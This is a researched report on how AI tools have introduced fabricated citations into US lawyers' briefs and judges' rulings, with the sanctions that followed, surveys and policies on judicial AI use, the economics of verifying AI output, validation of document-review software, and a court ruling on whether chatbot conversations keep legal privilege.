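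John Farris, who had pleaded guilty, was challenging an increase in his sentencing level for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, then worked for six hours on the brief it drafted. He followed the same process for a second brief.

All the authorities were real, so only reading them would have exposed the errors. Howe's brief cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar sentencing increase, but the court had upheld it. The court did set aside an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but over a counting question irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant in that case had admitted supervising others.

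Howe told the Sixth Circuit that he was not familiar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired in August 2025. The case shows that a lawyer with a long career can spend hours editing a draft and still leave false law in it if nobody checks the sources. Improving the prose may even make a bad draft more convincing.

The judges warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They cited the tests by Magesh and colleagues, and held that Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to staff.

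The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. The episode also used public resources, because the judges spent time investigating and a publicly funded programme had to supply the new lawyer.

### Lending a signature

A lawyer from another state often needs a local lawyer to join the case, and that local counsel may sign papers that the visiting team wrote. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, with no exception for local counsel who sign another team's work.

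Five lawyers signed the filings in *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, a Kansas patent case that ended in combined fines of $12,000. Sandeep Seth, one of the visiting lawyers, used ChatGPT and verified nothing. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes what the others did. Michael Doell helped with drafting but made no reasonable inquiry into the citations. Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula did not read the papers before they signed. David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, read them but did not check the citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

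Judge Julie Robinson held that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, according to Bar and Bench. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026) adds that she ordered training, compliance measures and self-reporting to disciplinary authorities.

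Cooper's lapse is the most instructive of the five because he had a concrete reason to distrust the team's citations and still did not look them up.

The invented citations also hurt the client, Lexos, because Robinson refused it a "do-over" of the faulty filing, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge slams patent lawyers for AI hallucinated cites in brief* reports. Overstock won the case in March 2026, but Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc* (2026) attributes the win to a mismatch between Lexos's theory of infringement and the court's reading of the patents, so the defeat should not be blamed on the citations.

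In Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees filed invented citations. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that one lawyer on each side used AI without checking its output, and the other two signed the filings electronically without reviewing them. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case an example of "the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

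Aycock fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each, removed all four lawyers and cancelled the trial, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations*. Both clients lost their lawyers and trial date, whether or not their claims had merit. Kathleen Wilson, one of the lawyers who had used AI, testified that she did not know it could invent sources, the Mississippi Free Press reports.

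In *LiveVideo*, a case described in the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, a New York lawyer let other people use his login for the federal courts' electronic filing system. They filed papers under his name that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a line introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text", apparently left over from a chatbot's answer.

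In September 2025 the *LiveVideo* court imposed a joint financial penalty on the lawyer and his client, and referred the lawyer to its grievance committee. The court treated the AI drafting as evidence that he had given up his duties, but based the penalty on other grounds, including the lawsuit's improper purpose. The filings continued, and in June 2026 the judge granted the defendants' request for sanctions over another set of motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication.

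### Policies that nobody followed

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan Cromwell files emergency please dont sanction us* (2026), it also advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI. In April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion for Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. The motion contained fabricated citations and, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

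The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing. Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to the judge on 18 April to apologise. His letter referred to the firm's "comprehensive policies and training requirements", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm had not followed its own protocols. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process also missed the errors.

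Someone ignored the rules on using AI, and the mistakes then got through a review that should have caught them whatever their source. The review failure is more worrying because a firm can never be sure that everyone follows the AI rules.

The firm responded to the discovery of its errors much better than Feldman or Goldberg Segalla did. Dietderich learned of the problem on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. The ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* mentions a three-page list of errors. The firm also reviewed all its other filings in the matter and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Goldberg Segalla would have spared its clients and opponents months of argument if it had reread its own motions as quickly.

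Goldberg Segalla also had a policy, which from July 2023 prohibited AI use without approval from firm leadership and the IT department. On 12 March 2025, five days before Mason filed the motion citing *Mack*, the firm replaced the ban with a rule requiring lawyers to review AI output meticulously. Mason gave the ban as a reason he hadn't suspected anything, which means the policy had made him less careful. A ban can have this effect whenever a supervisor treats it as proof that people complied. Rock Fusco & Connelly note that in the Mississippi case, too, one of the lawyers who used AI had ignored a firm policy requiring her to verify all research.

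A solo lawyer may say she checks her citations when she doesn't. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a New York order concerning Tricia Lindsay, who had filed two briefs with fabricated citations. She never explained where the citations had come from, but she swore that she typically checks case names and citations by hand against legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein found this obviously false for the briefs at issue, because a manual check would have exposed each fabricated citation instantly. He fined her $2,500.

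Time pressure is common in these accounts. Feldman had no time for the library, and Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion. In May 2026, a lawyer in a case about federal layoffs told a California judge that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained "phantom" quotations. A lack of time is a convenient excuse, so these statements prove little on their own. But a lawyer who uses AI because time is short will also have little time to check its output.

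### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that the problem is economic. His paper *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) proposes that any efficiency gained from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes him as saying that the value can only be judged after subtracting the cost of verification from the savings in time, salaries and other resources.

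In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) gives two reasons why checking AI output remains a lot of work. The models have no built-in link to the facts, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers must still vouch for everything they submit. He calls the paradox a hypothesis and does not rule out all uses of AI.

The article in Above the Law gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI tool for research that would take 10 hours by hand and gets an answer with 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. If checking takes exactly eight hours and prompting takes half an hour, the lawyer saves an hour and a half. That saving disappears once checking takes about 23 minutes per citation.

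The table extends that example with other tasks. Apart from the 10 and eight hours, the figures are invented.

| Task | By hand | Prompting | Full check | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with 25 sound citations | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| The same, with 3 invented cases to chase and replace | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5 | -3 |
| Finding one passage in a long transcript where a witness admits a fact | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
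| Establishing that the transcript contains no such passage | 12 | 0.25 | 12 | -0.25 |

The last two rows use the same transcript and the same software. If the program finds an admission, the lawyer can check it by reading that page, but if it finds nothing, only a full reading can prove that it missed nothing. AI saves the most time when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Leigh Vickery, writing in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work, but the transcript example suggests that even an important task can be quick to check.

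Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) rejects Yuvaraj's claim that verifying AI output can cancel out the time it saves. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and each other's drafts, so checking AI output isn't a new kind of work, and that editing a decent first draft is faster than writing from nothing. It also notes that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

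A commenter there replied that the last point needs no data, because a lawyer can spend a long time hunting for a case that does not exist, and textbooks and conventional databases don't cause that problem. This is a fair answer for tools that often invent cases, but it becomes weaker as invented cases become rarer.

Lawyers already have a duty to read the 25 cases no matter who found them, so it is wrong to attribute all eight hours of reading to AI. But if the 10 hours by hand include those eight, AI can save time only on the other two. On this view, Yuvaraj is roughly right about research and much less right about drafting, summarising for internal use or searching documents. Settling the matter would require timing lawyers doing the work with and without AI, which neither side has done.

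*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify less if earlier testing of a tool gives them a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Few lawyers could run such a test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 citation in 100 is bad, a lawyer would have to check about 300 in a row without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Even then, a brief with 20 citations could have up to an 18% chance of containing a bad one. The result may also soon be out of date because, as *From Process to Evidence* points out, models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name.

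The quickest part of checking, confirming that a cited case exists, would have prevented much of the harm in the worst cases. At two minutes each, Feldman could have looked up all 60 of his in two hours. He would still have had to read them, and Yuvaraj's arithmetic holds for that work. Because he skipped the check, MacMull spent about 73 hours on the consequences and a client lost the case.

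## How have AI errors entered judges' own rulings?

False material has reached judges' rulings mainly when a member of the judge's staff used AI on a draft or when the judge signed text that one side's lawyer wrote. The best-documented examples of AI use by staff are two rulings that US federal judges removed from the public docket (the court's official record of a case) on the same day in July 2025.

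### The Neals and Wingate rulings

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued his ruling on 30 June 2025 in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July with a list of errors, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set out in a letter to the judge. The ruling attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited, and described motions to dismiss as denied when other judges had granted them. These last mistakes presented decisions in favour of defendants as decisions against them, in a case where CorMedix was itself asking for dismissal.

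Neals withdrew the ruling the next day, noting only that it had been "entered in error". In October Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the law school's policy and that of the judge's chambers (his office and staff). He had given the chambers policy only verbally. An early draft then went onto the docket before the usual rounds of review and cite-checking.

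Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had less time to correct his mistake, because his ruling of 20 July was a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency measure that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law, made factual claims that the record did not support, and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the problems. On 23 July, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. He called the errors "clerical" and declined to explain them.

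In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had again reached the docket without the usual review. By "clerical" he had meant that his staff failed to confirm some information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong. The word understates the problem, because the order misquoted the law it suspended.

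Neither judge explained who put the draft on the docket or whether he himself had read it first. Their account is plausible, but it is also the most reassuring one, because it implies that the normal review would have caught all the errors.

After the errors, Neals put in writing his rule that clerks and interns may not use generative AI, and he tightened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

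A written ban is harder to misunderstand than a spoken one, but the intern had already ignored two policies. Wingate's printouts would expose the kind of errors Neals made, such as a false quotation from a case, but not most of the errors in Wingate's own order. A printed case can't show that a plaintiff does not exist or that someone has misquoted a statute. The second clerk could catch those errors by comparing the draft with the statute and the case file. The printouts may help most by making staff less likely to docket a draft by mistake, because a draft with no cases attached is obviously unfinished.

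Grassley also asked both judges to restore the original rulings to the public record. They refused, partly to stop people without lawyers from citing those rulings. The courts have kept copies, and Wingate's first order is attached to a later motion. Grassley had complained that Neals's replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed out that a footnote did. Removing a bad ruling protects later litigants but makes such errors harder to find and count. A public copy marked "withdrawn" would protect litigants and keep the error on record.

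### Why an error in a ruling is worse than one in a brief

The other side can check a lawyer's brief before the judge rules, but a ruling can take effect before anyone outside the judge's office has read it. Wingate's order paused a state law immediately, and Neals's ruling stood for 22 days before CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him. During that time, any lawyer could have cited it as a federal decision, and readers would have had more reason to trust its false quotations than if they had appeared in a brief.

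The winner has little incentive to report mistakes in a favourable ruling, so catching them depends mostly on the loser. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any adverse decision for invented material, because this costs less than an appeal. The advice is sensible but works best for litigants with good lawyers. The losing side had a corporate law firm in Neals's case and a state attorney general in Wingate's. A tenant or divorced parent without a lawyer is much less likely to suspect that a judge has cited something false, or to have a database to check it with.

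### Signing a draft written by one side

American trial judges often announce a decision and ask one side's lawyer to write the formal order for them to sign. This saves time, but a lawyer's unchecked research can go straight into a ruling.

In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her only by a published notice. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that the order appeared to have been prepared by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). The appeals court suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases in the order.

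Lynch defended the order on appeal with a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. She cited one of them to support a request for her fees. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allowed.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, appeal courts usually presume that the trial judge followed the law, and her husband argued that this prevented the court from reviewing the judge's findings. The appeal court held that the two invented cases were enough to overcome the presumption. It cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

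The lawyer who drafts a judge's order can also be on the losing side. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute between former partners over a dog. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article on pet custody that cited an invented decision, *Marriage of Twigg*, and Munoz repeated the citation in a declaration to the court. A commissioner acting as a temporary judge refused Torres visits with the dog and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included *Twigg* and another false citation without checking them, and the commissioner signed the order.

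When Torres appealed, Munoz's lawyer, Bonar, cited *Twigg* again. She later said she had assumed someone had already checked the citations in the court's official record. The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how each person accepted the case because the previous person had. Before admitting that *Twigg* did not exist, Bonar insisted it was real and supplied a false decision date and two more false references, which she conceded may have come from AI tools.

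The appeal court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the state bar. It agreed that the order should not have relied on invented cases, but upheld it because Torres's own lawyer had written the order and had not objected to the citations. The court also warned judges to verify authorities before they sign (Daily Journal, *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*). In *Don't sign blind* (Barmann, 2026), a supervising judge argues that judges now share responsibility for this check with lawyers.

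A judge can make the same mistake by copying from a brief. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had sought a protective order for her son, alleging that his father had hit him. The father's closing brief cited a non-existent case, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005), and the mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge that it did not exist. The judge still copied that part of the brief almost word for word into a ruling for the father, including a missing space after a section symbol. The citation dated the case to 2005 but placed it in a series of law reports that began in 2016, so a glance at it could have raised suspicion.

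The ruling also copied the brief's misstatement of the law. California's statute lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough for a protective order. The judge treated one of them, a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, as a requirement in every case. This error could have changed the result, since causing bodily injury is also on the list. The appeal court reversed the decision in May 2026, about 17 months after the ruling, and ordered a new judge to take over. It did not determine whether AI had produced the fake case, which entered the ruling despite a warning from opposing counsel.

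Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, argues that appeal courts should reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, whether or not the error changed the result, because nobody can properly review reasoning based on cases that do not exist. But under this rule, a lawyer could deliberately leave a fake case in a draft order, then keep quiet after a win and appeal after a loss. *Torres Campos* prevents that, but leaves a partly fictional order in force. A narrower rule, requiring reversal unless the appealing party wrote the false text, would fit all three outcomes.

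Some judges try to stop these errors before they reach a ruling. Eleven days after the *Shahid* decision, a judge in another Georgia court adopted the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A certificate makes someone responsible for the citations, but the judge still has to look up the cases to know whether the certificate is true.

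### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a December 2025 survey of American federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports replies from 112 of the 502 randomly sampled judges. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily.

The first figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points from random sampling. The 390 judges who did not reply are a much bigger source of uncertainty. If none of them used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges embarrassed about using AI could easily avoid the question by not replying.

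Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed AI tool later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three who had reported weekly use. They may not think of the AI features in Westlaw, the most widely used tool in the survey, as AI.

Legal research was the most common use, with 30% of judges reporting it for themselves and 40% for others in their chambers. Only two of 110 judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, as Wingate's clerk did. However, judges may not know what their staff do, and a few admitted this. One judge wrote that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake.

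The judges' policies look varied, but their comments suggest that the practical differences are often small.

| Policy for staff in chambers | Share of 108 judges | How one judge in the group described it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI must not write orders, opinions or communications |
| Permitted | 25.9% | Clerks may research with AI, but it may not reason or write for them |
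| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Research only, and staff must verify the sources |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use Westlaw's AI for research but nothing else |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Westlaw or Lexis products for research, not drafting |

The remaining judges had nobody working in their chambers. All five descriptions allow some research and either exclude drafting or do not mention it, so a count of "bans" is a poor guide to what clerks actually do. The survey also had no question about whether policies were in writing, so the share of chambers with a written policy is unknown. Before July 2025, for example, Neals could truthfully have ticked "formally prohibited" on the basis of a spoken rule.

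*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a questionnaire sent to 135 state judges in San Diego County drew a response rate of 10% to 12%, or about 15 people. Most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI, and several had tried AI tools but stopped using them after getting inaccurate information.

### Guidance to judges and their staff

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, issued interim guidance to judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. The guidance, written by a task force set up earlier that year, warns against delegating decisions to AI and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their AI use. It also says that users and those who approve the use of AI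 are accountable for the work.

These are suggestions, and they leave each court to decide which tasks AI may do. Verification was already supposed to be standard practice in Neals's and Wingate's chambers. The guidance, as the office describes it, has no specific safeguard against docketing the wrong draft. The office told Grassley that it does not systematically track how judges respond to suspected AI use in litigants' filings, and it gave no count of judges' own errors.

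The guidance was meant to be temporary, but apparently no binding national policy had replaced it by June 2026. That month, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported that each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy. In September, misuse of AI was among the main topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Overley's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* (2026).

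State rules differ in whom they cover. New York's interim policy applies to all judges and court employees, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. California's model policy, summarised in California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), covers any use of generative AI by staff, but covers judges only when they use it for tasks outside deciding cases. Each court may modify the policy, decline to adopt it or ban generative AI entirely. In the United Kingdom, judges and tribunal members received revised guidance in late 2025, according to *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025).

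### Should judges ban AI or train staff to use it?

Judges who favour a ban doubt that the time saved is worth the risk. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues let clerks try CoCounsel, then banned AI for case research and decisions after the whole team agreed that the dangers outweighed the benefits. Another was reluctant to use AI and did not think the chambers had been at a great disadvantage without it. Some judges also worry that clerks will lose skills they no longer practise. A ban is simple to explain to an intern who stays only a few weeks, and it does not depend on the intern recognising a bad answer.

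The main argument against a ban is that it may only lead people to hide their AI use. Neals had a ban, and he learned about the intern's use of ChatGPT too late. A judge who believes nobody is using AI may also check less carefully, as the lead lawyer did at Goldberg Segalla. A complete ban is also impractical because ordinary legal software now contains AI. Neals exempts research tools with built-in AI from his ban, and the cite-checking tool in his chambers also uses AI.

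Supporters of training say there is too little of it. Fewer than four in ten judges in the survey recalled their court administration offering any, and 29% of all respondents had attended. Law360 reports that the National Center for State Courts knows of no state system that requires judges to take AI training. Training could help staff choose safer tools and recognise suspicious output. But knowledge alone is a weak safeguard. Danielle Malaty of Goldberg Segalla had written about the risks of unchecked AI and still put a fabricated case into a draft.

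One judge in the survey avoided the dispute by letting clerks use AI, books, Google or even a cousin, provided the arguments had merit and the cases were real. This rule covers errors from every source, including a lawyer's proposed order, but it works only if someone looks up the cases before the ruling is issued. By Neals's and Wingate's own accounts, nobody had completed that check on the rulings they withdrew.

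## What goes wrong when lawyers and courts set up AI tools badly?

Some errors happen before there is any output to check. A lawyer may choose a bad cut-off for a document search, misread the screen, or type a client's secrets into a chatbot whose terms let its owner share them. Careful reading afterwards often can't fix these errors, because the lawyer never sees the documents the software missed and can't easily take back documents already sent out.

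### How lawyers train and test document review software

Technology-assisted review software learns from the lawyers' labels and gives each unread document a score. Someone then has to choose a cut-off. The lawyers hand over the documents that score above it, sometimes after reading them, and usually nobody reads the rest.

A lower cut-off raises recall because more of the relevant documents score above it, but it usually lowers precision because more irrelevant ones do too. The right balance depends on the case. Missed documents hurt the side that asked for them, while irrelevant ones waste its time and can expose private information.

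Lawyers measure that balance by checking the software's results on a random sample of the whole collection. A lawyer labels each document in the sample, ideally without seeing the software's answer, and then compares the labels with the software's answers. Suppose the lawyer finds 80 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, and the software flagged 160, including 60 of those 80. Recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and precision is 60 out of 160, or 38%. The sample has to include documents below the cut-off so that the lawyer can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

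A team may also keep a control set, a sample that lawyers label early and hold back from training. The team uses it to estimate recall and precision while the software is still learning. The control set and the final validation sample should give similar results, and a large gap between them means something has gone wrong.

### The airline case

Air passengers accused the four largest U.S. airlines of conspiring to restrain trade. Two settled, leaving United and Delta as defendants. In March 2018, United and the passengers agreed on how United would test its document review, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*. United had to reach an estimated recall of at least 75%, and to aim higher if it could with "a reasonable level of precision". It also had to report the counts from a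 validation sample so that the passengers' lawyers could calculate recall and precision themselves.

United sent its figures on 27 April, one business day before the deadline for handing over the documents. It reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58% from the control set. The passengers' lawyers used the validation counts to calculate a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%. The two sides exchanged emails about the difference until late July, when United said it had misreported the control-set figures. The correct figures matched the validation sample.

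By then, United had given the passengers' lawyers 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were relevant. The table shows what each pair of figures implies if the whole collection contained 600,000 relevant documents, as the validation figures suggest.

| | Figures United misreported | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 97.4% |
| Precision | 58% | 16.7% |
| Relevant documents handed over | 510,000 | 585,000 |
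| Irrelevant documents handed over | 370,000 | 2.9 million |
| Total | 880,000 | 3.5 million |

The passengers got about 75,000 more relevant documents and 2.5 million more irrelevant ones than the misreported figures implied, or 34 irrelevant documents for each extra relevant one. Delta argued that a reviewer could get through three documents a minute, which the passengers called "preposterous". Even at that speed, reading the irrelevant documents would take about 16,000 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for each of the 70 lawyers on the passengers' review team.

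United replied that the passengers "got what they bargained for", because they had always pressed for high recall. This was partly fair, since by United's account they had approved a recall of 85% without asking about precision. But Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly pointed out that the agreement mentioned precision too. She found that the passengers could not have expected precision of 16.7%, but did not decide whether that figure was reasonable. In September 2018 she granted the six-month extension they wanted and ruled out further extensions.

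The validation counts were correct and revealed the problem, but they came too late to fix it without starting the process again. United's lawyers could have caught the error by calculating precision from their own validation counts and comparing it with the control set before sending any documents. They could also have read 100 random documents from the outgoing set. About 58 of them would have been relevant at 58% precision, but only about 17 at 16.7%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

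### Testing document review by language models

A lawyer using a language model describes in a prompt what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document. Lawyers can test the labels as before, by comparing them with an expert's labels on a random sample.

In 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested two Relativity tools on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data. An expert labelled a random 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Relativity's aiR, which uses a language model, found 64 of the 73, a recall of 87.7%, with a precision of 28.6%. Redgrave reported a recall of only 64.4% for Relativity's older learning software.

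These figures are imprecise because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for aiR's recall runs from 77.9% to 94.2%. Halving its width would take a sample about four times as large, so a lawyer who needs a precise recall figure for a collection with few relevant documents has to review many documents.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Redgrave measured aiR's labels directly, but measured the older software only after contract lawyers had read the documents it found and removed those they thought irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman compared the recall of both tools before and after such a review.

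| | Recall of the software alone | Recall after the contract lawyers' review |
|---|---|---|
| aiR (language model) | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older learning software | 97.2% | 64% |

The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which limited what either tool could achieve when these lawyers did the final review. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had marked relevant. Disagreement on this scale is common among professional reviewers and doesn't prove that either side was careless, but it means that a recall figure depends on whose judgement the tester treats as correct.

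The older software's 97.2% looks better than it is. It apparently comes from counting as found all 34,409 documents that the contract lawyers had read in the order the software ranked them. That was 76% of the collection, while aiR flagged about 22%. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over everything the older software found would probably cost too much. They favour a method they developed themselves, which learns from 2,000 labelled documents and performed about as well as aiR in their tests. Grossman also gave expert evidence for the passengers in the airline case. They are therefore not neutral, but their point about comparing different stages is sound.

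Setting the cut-off is also harder with a language model. The older software ranks documents, so a lawyer can stop at any point and watch how often new relevant ones turn up. Redgrave's two workable choices with aiR were to count only documents labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive", or to also count those labelled "marginal" and those the tool had failed to process properly. It needed the second choice to reach 88%. A lawyer who leaves out the marginal category without testing the effect could lose many relevant documents with no sign of it on the screen.

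A sound test therefore measures the exact set of documents that will go to the other side, after any human review and with the final choice of categories. A vendor's recall figure from another case or an earlier stage can't replace this test.

### The Wells Fargo disclosure

In 2017 a lawyer for the bank Wells Fargo released confidential client data because she misunderstood what her review software was showing her. The software searched for agreed terms, and the reports do not describe it as AI, but a user could make the same mistake with any tool that shows only part of a larger set.

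Gary Sinderbrand, a former Wells Fargo employee, was suing his brother Steven, who still worked there, for defamation, and asked the bank for its emails with Steven. As CU Times (2017) reports, the bank agreed to search four people's email accounts and used an outside company to do it. Angela Turiano, the bank's outside lawyer, then went through the results in that company's software to remove anything privileged or confidential.

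The screen the lawyer used could show only a limited number of documents at a time. She told the court that she thought the set was complete but had "only reviewed the first thousand documents", according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). The documents she had not reviewed were also released. They included names, Social Security numbers and financial details of tens of thousands of the bank's wealthiest clients, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info*.

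Turiano had also sent the files without a protective order or confidentiality agreement. Such agreements often include a "clawback" clause, which requires the other side to return documents sent by mistake. The law firm Mintz (2017) pointed out that without one, the bank had to go to court to get the files back. Sinderbrand's lawyer told the bank about the data on 20 July, and *The New York Times* published the story the next day. A second Mintz article (2017) reports that a New York judge granted the bank a temporary restraining order on 26 July. By then, reporters already knew what the files contained.

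Turiano operated the software and was the last person to check the set. She said she did not know about the limit. If the screen did not show it, the software's maker shares the blame, but she could have found the gap without understanding the software. She only needed to ask the search company how many documents it had found and compare that number with how many she had reviewed. Opening the last few files in the outgoing set would also have been a quick test, since she would not have recognised them.

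### How a chatbot can cost a client legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep what they tell their lawyers secret from opponents and prosecutors. In American federal courts, it generally covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Someone who gives privileged information to an outsider can lose the protection, and in 2026 courts began deciding whether a chatbot company counts as an outsider.

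Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare his defence when he already knew he was the target of a criminal investigation. His reports outlined what he might argue and drew partly on information from his lawyers, and he later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

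The judge gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege, though he called the third a closer question:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- They were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
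- Heppner did not use Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Sending his lawyers the results later did not make the documents privileged.

Rakoff added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed was originally privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This may be the most worrying part for other clients, because they could easily paste a lawyer's email into a chatbot to get a simpler explanation.

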